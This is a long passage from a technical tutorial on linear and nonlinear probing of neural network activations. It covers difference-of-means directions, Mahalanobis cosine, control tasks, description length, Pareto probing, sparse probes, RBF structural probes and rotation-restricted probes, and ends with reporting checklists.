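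*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a simple model in which an activation is the sum of the intended concept times its direction, an unwanted concept times another direction, and noise. If the unwanted concept varies independently of the intended one in the data used for the estimate, it averages out of the difference of means, leaving only the intended direction.

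This result depends on that condition. Suppose the noise n in the toy network averages +0.5 when y = 1 and −0.5 when y = −1, perhaps because the positive examples all came from one website. The class means then differ by (3, 1) instead of (2, 0), so the pattern includes part of the noise. The filter (1, −1) still recovers y perfectly. The difference of means reflects any difference in average activation between the two sets of examples, whatever its cause.

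*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probing with steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the output, in three instruction-tuned language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe direction was never the best steering direction. Steering consistently worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

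The difference of means wasn't always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27–56% more strongly, but this gain shrank or vanished when the positive and negative texts were closely matched. Steering with the pattern is therefore a reasonable default, but the best direction depends on the layer and the data.

### Standardising and mapping back

Before fitting a probe, many researchers standardise the activations. They subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation σ, which gives z = (h − mean)/σ. The penalty on large weights then treats all units alike. Without this step, a unit that barely varies would need a large weight to have much effect, which the penalty discourages.

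The probe now has weights w_z for the standardised units. Since w_z·z is a sum of terms w_z(h − mean)/σ, the equivalent weights for the original activations are

w_h = w_z / σ, unit by unit.

If two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a probe on their standardized activations weights them equally, w_z = (1, 1), its weights on the original activations are (0.1, 10). This vector points almost exactly along the second unit, which barely varies, although the probe relies on both units equally.

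The mapping is correct, and with a matching change to the bias the probe gives every example the same score as before. The only mistake is interpreting the vector as a direction. The pattern is mapped back by multiplying by each unit's standard deviation instead. A pattern of (1, 1) in standardised units becomes (10, 0.1), which correctly shows that nearly all of the change in activation is in unit 1.

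Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a case where this probably spoiled an experiment. He projected activations onto the probe direction and compared their average squared size with the same quantity for random directions. For most probe directions, the value was tens of times the random value. But for a pretrained Mamba model (a sequence model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention) trained to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Deleting that direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%. This is no evidence about what the model uses, because there was almost nothing along that direction to delete. Jiang now disregards any such test on a direction with less than three times the random value.

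### Comparing two probes

Researchers usually compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Two perfect probes can have a low cosine for at least two reasons.

Activations may encode the same property more than once. In an example from Jiang, both units of a network encode the property y, so the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each read it perfectly, though their cosine is 0.

The other reason is that a probe's weights are nearly arbitrary along directions in which the data barely vary. Suppose the toy network had a third unit that carried only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The probes (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 10) would both classify essentially every example correctly, because the third unit would shift the second probe's score by only about 0.1, while the label shifts it by 2. Yet the two probes point in very different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.14.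 A real activation space has thousands of these low-variance dimensions, and a probe fitted on a finite sample puts some weight on all of them by chance.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that earlier studies took low cosine similarity between truth probes from different domains as evidence that language models have no general representation of truth. This inference fails if most of the angle between the probes comes from dimensions that don't affect any prediction.

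The Mahalanobis cosine weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)).

If Σ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same data. It is 1 for Jiang's two probes, because they give identical scores, and 0.995 for (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 10).

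Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) showed in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that this number tracks how well a probe transfers to new data. They trained a probe on one dataset and a reference probe on another, computed the Mahalanobis cosine between the two using the second dataset's covariance, and plotted it against the first probe's AUROC on held-out examples from the second dataset. Across 24 datasets and three models, the points fell close to a straight line. The table shows how well a line fits (R²) for three kinds of cosine. The cosine in the middle column uses only the variance of each unit and ignores the correlations between units.

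| Model and datasets | Mahalanobis cosine | Variances only | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The explanation takes three steps. For a probe w, define the signal-to-noise ratio s as the gap between the class averages of its scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

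s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_within w).

If the scores in each class are Gaussian, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. If the classes are the same size and the best possible probe separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that best probe is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both formulas are S-shaped curves in s, and their bends nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other. The result is approximately

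AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS.

In the toy network, the poor probe (1, 0) and the perfect probe (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71. For the poor probe, s = 2/3, so its Mahalanobis cosine with the perfect probe is only 0.32. At that value, the straight line predicts an AUROC of 0.678, and the exact formula gives 0.681. The line can't hold for cosines near 1, because a cosine of 1 would give an AUROC of 1.06, above the maximum of 1. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte find that the curve flattens near the top.

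They also found conditions that weaken the relationship. On the truthfulness data for Llama-3.3-70B, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 when the within-class covariance replaced the full covariance, and to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference of means. In simulations, it fell to 0.84 when the classes were very unequal and to 0.67 when even the best probe separated them poorly.

This last failure may matter more than it appears to in their data. They measured how far apart the two classes are along the best probe's direction, in standard deviations within a class, and found at least 20 for every dataset, enough that the classes would never overlap. But they computed these values on the half of the data used for fitting, in thousands of dimensions and sometimes with only a few hundred examples, so the true separation is probably much smaller.

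Fitting the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the old probe's AUROC on them directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for saving the work of testing it. It also depends on the dataset through Σ, so the same two probes can have a high cosine on film reviews and a low one on news. Whether the angle between probes for two different concepts means anything is a separate question, which depends on the choice of inner product.

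### A probe as a sum of activations

A weight vector with 4,096 entries is hard to inspect, and it is tied to the coordinates of one model. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations while keeping its performance on the task. The probe can then be described by listing the inputs that produced those activations and the weight on each.

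The weight vector w of any ridge or logistic probe with a penalty on |w|² is already a weighted sum of training activations, because a part of w perpendicular to all of them would increase the penalty without changing any training score. The difference of means is also such a sum, with equal positive weights on the positive examples and equal negative weights on the negative ones. Both sums have a term for every training example, possibly thousands. Limiting the sum to ten terms makes it practical to read the corresponding inputs and look for what they have in common.

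In the toy network, the activation is (1, 0) when y = 1 and n = 0, and (0, −1) when y = 1 and n = −1. Their sum is the perfect filter (1, −1), although both examples are positive. Examples in a recipe, like entries in a filter, may be there to cancel noise.

Leask and Al Moubayed also report that their probes are invariant to affine transformations of the activation space, which matters when a developer fine-tunes a model. If fine-tuning changes every activation h to Ah + c, for some invertible matrix A and shift c, a stored weight vector is now wrong. Reapplying a recipe whose weights sum to zero to the new activations of the same inputs changes the direction from w to Aw. Multiplying Aw by the inverse of the new covariance matrix, as LDA does, then gives each input the same score, up to a constant, as applying the same procedure before fine-tuning.

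They found that when probes trained on a base model failed on its fine-tuned version, simple transformations of this sort were sometimes part of the cause. The structure of the activation space had changed less than other methods indicated. A drop in a probe's accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the property or reorganised how it represents it.

### Steps for choosing an estimator and reporting a direction

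To choose an estimator:

1. Decide whether you need a score or a direction. For a score, start with penalised logistic regression, or with ridge regression if the label is a number. For a direction to locate or steer with, start with the difference of means on closely matched examples.
2. Compare the number of examples with the number of dimensions. If there are fewer examples, LDA needs a shrunken covariance matrix and logistic regression needs a penalty.
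3. Choose the penalty on validation data that you use for neither fitting nor final scoring. With only a handful of positive examples, fix it beforehand, keep all the negatives and weight the classes equally.
4. Fit the difference of means as well, whatever you chose. If it predicts almost as well on held-out data, prefer it, since it has no settings to tune and tends to be more stable.

To report a direction:

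1. Give the model, layer, token position, dataset, estimator and penalty, and say whether you standardised the activations. State whether the published vector applies to the raw or the standardised ones, and include the bias and any means and standard deviations needed to reproduce the scores.
2. Label the vector as a filter or a pattern. If you fitted a filter, compute its pattern too and give the cosine between them.
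3. Refit on different subsets of the data and report the lowest cosine between any two of the resulting vectors.
4. Report how much the activations vary along the direction compared with random directions. If the ratio is near 1, don't draw conclusions from deleting it.
5. When comparing two probes, give the Mahalanobis cosine beside the ordinary one and name the dataset that supplied the covariance.
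6. Don't read meaning into individual weights of a filter, including their signs. If you want to say which units carry the property, use the pattern, and check first that nothing else differs between the two classes.

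## Choosing how expressive the probe may be

A probe can score well either because the network already represents the property in an easily readable form or because the probe has learned to compute it. A more expressive probe family, meaning one that can fit a wider range of functions, will detect more properties, but each success reveals less about the network. Although a probe that can only compare one neuron's activation with a threshold will miss almost every property, a high score from it is strong evidence that the network makes the property easy to read. Researchers disagree about how much to restrict the probe, and some see no reason to restrict it at all.

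### How much a linear probe can memorise

Many researchers treat linear probes as too simple for this to matter. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 shows that they can fit a great deal. It counts the yes-or-no labellings of N points that a linear probe with a bias can fit without error. Suppose the points lie in d dimensions and are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them share a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space). The count is then

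2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 2^N labellings altogether.

In the plane (d = 2), a probe can fit all 8 labellings of three points and 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot fit are those in which diagonal corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. It can fit half of the labellings of six points, 32 of 64.

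In d dimensions, the probe can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points and half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. For activations of width 4,096, these numbers are 4,097 and 8,194. The fraction of labellings it can fit drops steeply around the halfway point, from about 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400.

Perfect accuracy on 4,000 training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the label, because the probe would fit coin flips just as well. Held-out data normally reveal this, since a probe that memorised coin flips is right only about half the time on new examples. But they may not reveal it if the new examples share something with the training examples besides the property, such as the same words. A probe can then memorise a label for each word and score well on new sentences.

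### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same in every context, so "dog" might always be a preposition. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task.

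Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, using 39,832 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags. An MLP here is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers between the activation and the output.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
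| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Replacing a linear probe with an MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random tags. The linear probe was much less prone to fitting random tags, but it still learned 71% of them.

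Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it barely changed the MLPs' selectivity on this task. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and the right penalty on large weights all increased selectivity. The usual remedies for overfitting are meant to narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy, but here memorising words raises both.

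The second task was to find each word's parent in the sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it modifies or depends on. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A one-layer MLP scored 92.3 on real syntax and 93.0 on the control. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, scored 89.0 on real syntax and 82.4 on the control. After they tuned all the probes for selectivity, a two-layer MLP still led the bilinear probe on real syntax by 92.8 to 91.0. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that a bilinear function can't extract some of the syntax in ELMo. The MLP also led on the control task, by 89.8 to 83.1, so memorisation could explain the difference equally well.

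Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut to the tag.

If they are right, the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained a prompt for the frozen network instead of a classifier on its activations. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the study's other tests had suggested it was the best. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have relied on memorised words.

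The random labels also have to be assigned by whatever feature the researcher worries the probe could use as a shortcut. For part of speech, word identity is a sensible choice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* assigned its control labels by a state's position in the chain of reasoning, because position was the likely shortcut.

### Why limit the probe at all?

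Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a good probe should be simple. Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers want to know how much the activations R reveal about a property T, such as part of speech. The natural measure is the mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known.
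2. Nobody knows H(T | R), but a probe's average loss in bits is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the best one, however large it is.
3. No two sentences produce exactly the same activations. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so a collision is vanishingly unlikely. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence S from its activations.
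4. Processing a variable cannot add information about something else. Encoding the sentence therefore can't raise the information about T, and neither can decoding it again: I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S). All three quantities must be equal.
5. The activations thus contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure a fact about language, not about the network.

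If this is right, probing an untrained network that loses no information about its input would give the same result as probing BERT, a language model from 2018. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the property.

They also tested this with real probes. For each of 11 languages, they trained 50 deep MLPs, kept the best, and compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave more information about part of speech in only five of the languages. It gave more information about the labels of links in a dependency tree in all 11, but at most 12% more.

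In the other six languages, the estimate for BERT fell below the one for fastText, by up to 0.13 bits in Turkish. If step 3 holds, BERT's activation cannot actually contain less information about the property than the fastText vector does, because the activation determines the word and the word determines the vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning from limited data. So even the largest probes they could train partly measured how easy the property was to learn.

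Pimentel and colleagues' objections to control tasks are more practical. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, since that is a real part of knowing a language. They add that a lookup table with no trained weights can easily solve a control task. The two groups disagree most clearly about singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, which Hewitt and Liang's MLP often labelled as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had combined two separate features, "ends like a plural" and "is a name", which the linear probe was less able to combine. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. That is true about which tags are correct, but a more accurate probe can be less faithful to the network, because it may have added a step that the network doesn't perform.

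The five steps seem mathematically sound. The weak point is step 1, because few researchers who ask whether a layer encodes a property mean the total information in the layer. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but they left others to define "easier".

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

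I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals R² times the variance of the label, up to a constant factor. A researcher who reports a linear probe's R² or loss is therefore already measuring V-information.

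Their main example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the two versions are equally informative by the ordinary measure. But the encrypted version contains almost no usable information for any realistic reader, and decrypting it creates usable information.

In the Othello example, a disc's colour is m × t, where m is +1 or −1 depending on whether the disc belongs to the player to move, and t is +1 or −1 depending on which colour is to move. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. An activation (m, t) determines the colour, so it holds one bit of ordinary information about it. The best logistic regression on (m, t) always gives black a probability of 0.5, so the V-information for linear probes is zero. If a later layer adds a unit that carries m × t, the V-information for linear probes rises to one bit, while the ordinary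 information stays the same. Similarly, linear probes on image classifiers do better at deeper layers because those layers make information about the class easier for a linear probe to use.

Limiting the probe family also makes usable information easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as long as the family isn't too rich. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which measures the usable information about a label beyond what a second variable provides. With word identity as the second variable, this measure would address much the same concern as a control task.

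The result depends on the choice of the probe family V, and the theory doesn't determine which V is right. If the claim is that a property is linearly readable, V is the linear family by definition. If the claim is about what the network does, V should resemble what later layers can compute. Linear predictors approximate the way attention copies information reasonably well, but they are a poor approximation of the nonlinear feed-forward blocks.

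### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct.

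Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the two build it together. Alice sends a first block of labels without any help, both train a probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe to send the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far. For n labels from K classes, in blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the online code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

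where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

The table illustrates this with 16 yes-or-no labels. The probabilities are invented, and each applies to every correct label in its block. One probe learns a property that is easy to read, and the other slowly memorises an arbitrary one.

| Labels sent | Training examples | Readable: probability | Readable: bits | Arbitrary: probability | Arbitrary: bits |
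|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 4.2 | | 9.5 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits to encode. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 16 examples, but one compresses the labels more than twice as well as the other.

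Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using the two-layer MLP that had shown low selectivity. The real and control tasks each have about 950,000 training labels, and sending either set without a probe would take roughly 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
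| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the MLP was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten MLP sizes tested, while the real tags never took more bits. Code length also separated a trained ELMo from one with random weights above layer 0. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

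A second version of the method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that add more bits than they save. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two versions of the method gave similar results.

Description length and selectivity can still rank layers differently. Layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity. This is because selectivity subtracts how easily the probe can memorise words from a layer, which is harder at layer 2, while description length depends only on the task being probed. Layer 1 is the better choice for a researcher who wants to know where part of speech is easiest to read. Someone worried that the probe is really reading word identity has a reason to prefer layer 2.

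Code lengths depend on the probe family, the training procedure and the amount of data, so they are comparable only when all three are the same. The variational code also depends on a prior, a starting assumption about which probe weights are likely, and a researcher could pick a prior that favours a preferred probe.

### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, prefer not to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity to one number. They argue that a researcher who considers only accuracy is doing ordinary language engineering, and that one who considers only simplicity reaches the absurd conclusion that the best input for very simple probes is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 everywhere else. This vector encodes only the word's identity, which is most of what a simple probe can use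 for a task like part-of-speech tagging.

They therefore train many probes of different complexity on each set of activations and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. One measure of complexity is the probe family's accuracy on its training data when the labels are randomly shuffled. Unlike a control task, the shuffle assigns labels without regard to the word, so this accuracy measures how well the probes can memorise individual examples.

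The area under the frontier summarizes it in one number. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and activations A have optimal probes with 80% accuracy at complexity 0.1 and 95% at 0.5. The area is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.795. Activations B, with 85% at 0.1 and 90% at 0.5, have an area of 0.79. The areas are almost equal, but which activations are better depends on how complex a probe is acceptable. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise publishing the curves along with the areas.

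On simple tasks, they got the odd result that fastText often seemed to encode more grammatical information than BERT. They attributed this to the tasks, since a word's identity nearly determines its part of speech. When they had probes reconstruct whole dependency trees instead, BERT and similar models did far better. Measuring a probe's complexity, by any method, doesn't help much if the label can be predicted from the word alone.

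### Fewer directions, neurons or features

A researcher can also restrict a probe with several outputs by limiting the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses. To limit the rank to r, the researcher writes the matrix as the product of two thinner ones with r as their shared dimension. For Hewitt and Liang's 45 part-of-speech tags, a rank of 10 cut the linear probe from about 46,000 weights to about 10,700 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so ten directions in ELMo's representations are enough to predict part of speech nearly as well as the full linear probe does.

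A softer limit penalises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the rank is 2 and the nuclear norm is 4. Neither the rank limit nor the nuclear norm helps much with a yes-or-no property, because a probe with one output already has rank 1, and its nuclear norm is the length of its weight vector, which an ordinary ridge penalty controls. Restricting the probe to rotations, with or without a separate scale for each coordinate, limits how it can stretch the space instead of how many directions it reads.

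Sparsity works for yes-or-no properties too. A sparse probe gives nonzero weights to only k neurons. The researcher either searches for the best k or adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero. Cover's formula implies that a probe on one neuron can fit 2N labellings of N points, so a probe that picks the best of 4,096 neurons can fit at most 4,096 × 2N. For 18 points, that is at most 147,456 of the 262,144 possible labellings. A probe that picks ten neurons can't fit every labelling of 150 points, while a probe on all 4,096 neurons can fit every labelling of 4,097 points.

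A probe limited to a few neurons is much less able to score well by memorising. But a poor score is hard to interpret, because the network may represent the property along a direction spread across thousands of neurons. This is especially likely in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status.

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a way around this, because a probe can use a handful of their features instead of neurons. Choosing from many features adds little capacity. A probe that uses the single best of 100,000 features can fit every labelling of at most 22 points, compared with at most 17 when it chooses from 4,096 neurons.

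In practice, the gain has been small. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on such features where they ought to help most: with few examples, very unequal classes, mislabelled data, or a shift between training and test data. These probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but combining them with ordinary baselines, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, did not consistently beat using the baselines alone.

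This result is less surprising because a single sparse feature is usually a linear function of the activation followed by a cut-off, so a linear probe can already read nearly everything that one feature can. Using features should help mainly by narrowing the search. Sparse features may still be useful for describing what a probe reads, since the result concerns accuracy. But a researcher who reports a score for a sparse-feature probe should also report the score of a plain linear probe.

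### The case for nonlinear probes

The argument for going beyond linear probes is that networks don't have to store everything linearly. Lee and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found that some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. No linear probe can separate an inner circle from an outer one, but a probe that computes the squared length of the activation can.

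White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to add nonlinearity without adding parameters. They started from the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to recover dependency trees. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two steps apart in the tree. The structural probe learns a matrix B such that the distance between two words' activations after multiplication by B,

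d = |Bh₁ − Bh₂|,

is as close as possible to the number of steps between the words. An algorithm then builds the tree with the smallest total distance.

White and colleagues replaced this distance with others that use the same matrix. The most successful one used a radial basis function (RBF):

d_RBF² = 2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²).

They tested the probes on multilingual BERT in six languages. The table gives the percentage of correct links in the recovered trees and, in the last two columns, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

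| Language | Links, linear | Links, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF probe found more correct links than the linear probe in every language, and the differences were statistically significant. Two other nonlinear distances did not consistently improve on the linear probe. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. They also noted that the RBF formula resembles the one used to compute attention weights, so the probe may extract syntax in the same way the network does. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and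 again found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

These scores don't support the conclusion about nonlinear encoding. For any given B, the RBF distance increases whenever the linear distance does, so both rank the word pairs in a sentence in the same order. The tree with the smallest total distance and the rank correlation depend only on that order. Using the RBF probe's matrix in the original linear probe would therefore give the same trees and correlations. The linear probe scored lower because training produced a worse matrix for it.

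The likely reason is the training objective. The RBF distance can never exceed √2, so the probe can't match large distances, and training mainly improves its fit to words that are close together in the tree, which determine the links. White and colleagues give the same explanation for why the RBF probe did better on links than on correlations. Their experiment sensibly kept the number of parameters equal. It is good evidence that the original objective is poorly suited to building trees, but it isn't evidence that a linear map can't recover the syntax.

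### Interpreting a gap between linear and nonlinear scores

A nonlinear probe can outperform a linear one on the same activations for at least four reasons, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which of them apply.

| Reason for the gap | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe combines simpler properties that the network stores linearly | Disc colour in Othello, from ownership and turn | Look for a related label that a linear probe can read |
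| The network stores the property in a nonlinear form | Token position in some recurrent networks | Compare with an untrained copy, then alter the activations along the proposed form and see whether the output changes |
| The nonlinear probe memorises more | MLPs that find a word's parent in ELMo | Run both probes on a control task |
| The linear probe was trained badly | The structural probe | Refit it with another objective, penalty or more data |

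The first reason is easy to mistake for the second. Li and colleagues made this mistake with Othello, before Nanda and colleagues changed the label. A nonlinear probe may also find a property several layers before the network computes it. In the Othello example, the probe could compute the colour from m and t at a layer where the network had not yet multiplied them, and perhaps never would.

Altering the activations is the strongest of these checks, but the same trade-off applies, because a flexible enough map can make almost any hypothesis about the network appear to fit.

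If a large gap remains after all four checks, the network probably stores the property nonlinearly. If there is no gap, as with Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, the linear probe is good enough for reading the property, and the nonlinear one adds only capacity to memorise. Equal scores don't show that the network itself reads the property linearly, because a nonlinear component can also read a property stored along one direction.

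## Restricting the probe to rotations and other norm-preserving maps

A linear map can make a small difference between activations look large by stretching the space along one axis. A probe restricted to rotations preserves distances, so any difference it finds is as large as it was in the network. Whether this makes the result more faithful depends on what the researcher does with the rotated activations and on whether the network's own computation depends on lengths and angles.

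### Why a linear map that keeps lengths also keeps angles

Suppose Q is a linear map that keeps the length of every vector, so |Qz| = |z| for all z. For any two vectors x and y,

|x + y|² = |x|² + 2 x·y + |y|², and therefore x·y = (|x + y|² − |x|² − |y|²)/2.

A linear map Q that preserves the length of every vector also preserves inner products. The inner product can be written in terms of lengths as x·y = ½(‖x + y‖² − ‖x‖² − ‖y‖²). Because Q is linear, Qx + Qy = Q(x + y), so the same formula gives Qx·Qy in terms of the lengths of Q(x + y), Qx and Qy. These equal the lengths of x + y, x and y, so Qx·Qy = x·y. Q also preserves angles, because the cosine of an angle is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. In matrix form, preserving inner products means QᵀQ = I.

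The proof requires the map to be linear. For example, the map that doubles each point's angle in the plane and keeps its distance from the origin preserves every vector's length. But it sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the angle between them changes from 90° to 180°.

A linear map from 4,096 dimensions to 100 can't preserve the length of every vector, because it must send some nonzero vectors to zero. The closest equivalent to a rotation is a matrix with 100 perpendicular rows of length 1, which rotates the space and then drops all but 100 coordinates, so it can shorten vectors but never lengthen them.

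### When the restriction matters

Rotating the activations before fitting an ordinary linear classifier restricts nothing:

w·(Qh) + b = (Qᵀw)·h + b.

A linear probe with weights w on the rotated activations Qx is equivalent to a linear probe with weights Qᵀw on the original activations x. Qᵀw can be any vector, depending on w, so the rotated probe can memorise exactly as many random labels as the unrotated one. A ridge penalty doesn't change this, because Qᵀw has the same length as w. An L1 penalty does depend on the rotation, because it favours vectors that lie along the axes.

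Restricting the probe to a rotation matters when the step after the rotation is fixed. For example, the probe may have to reproduce given distances or lengths, or a single rotated coordinate may have to equal the label.

Suppose the average activations of two classes are 0.2 apart and the probe has to place them at a distance of 1. After any rotation they are still 0.2 apart, so the predicted distance is off by 0.8. A general linear map can produce the right distance by multiplying the relevant axis by 5.

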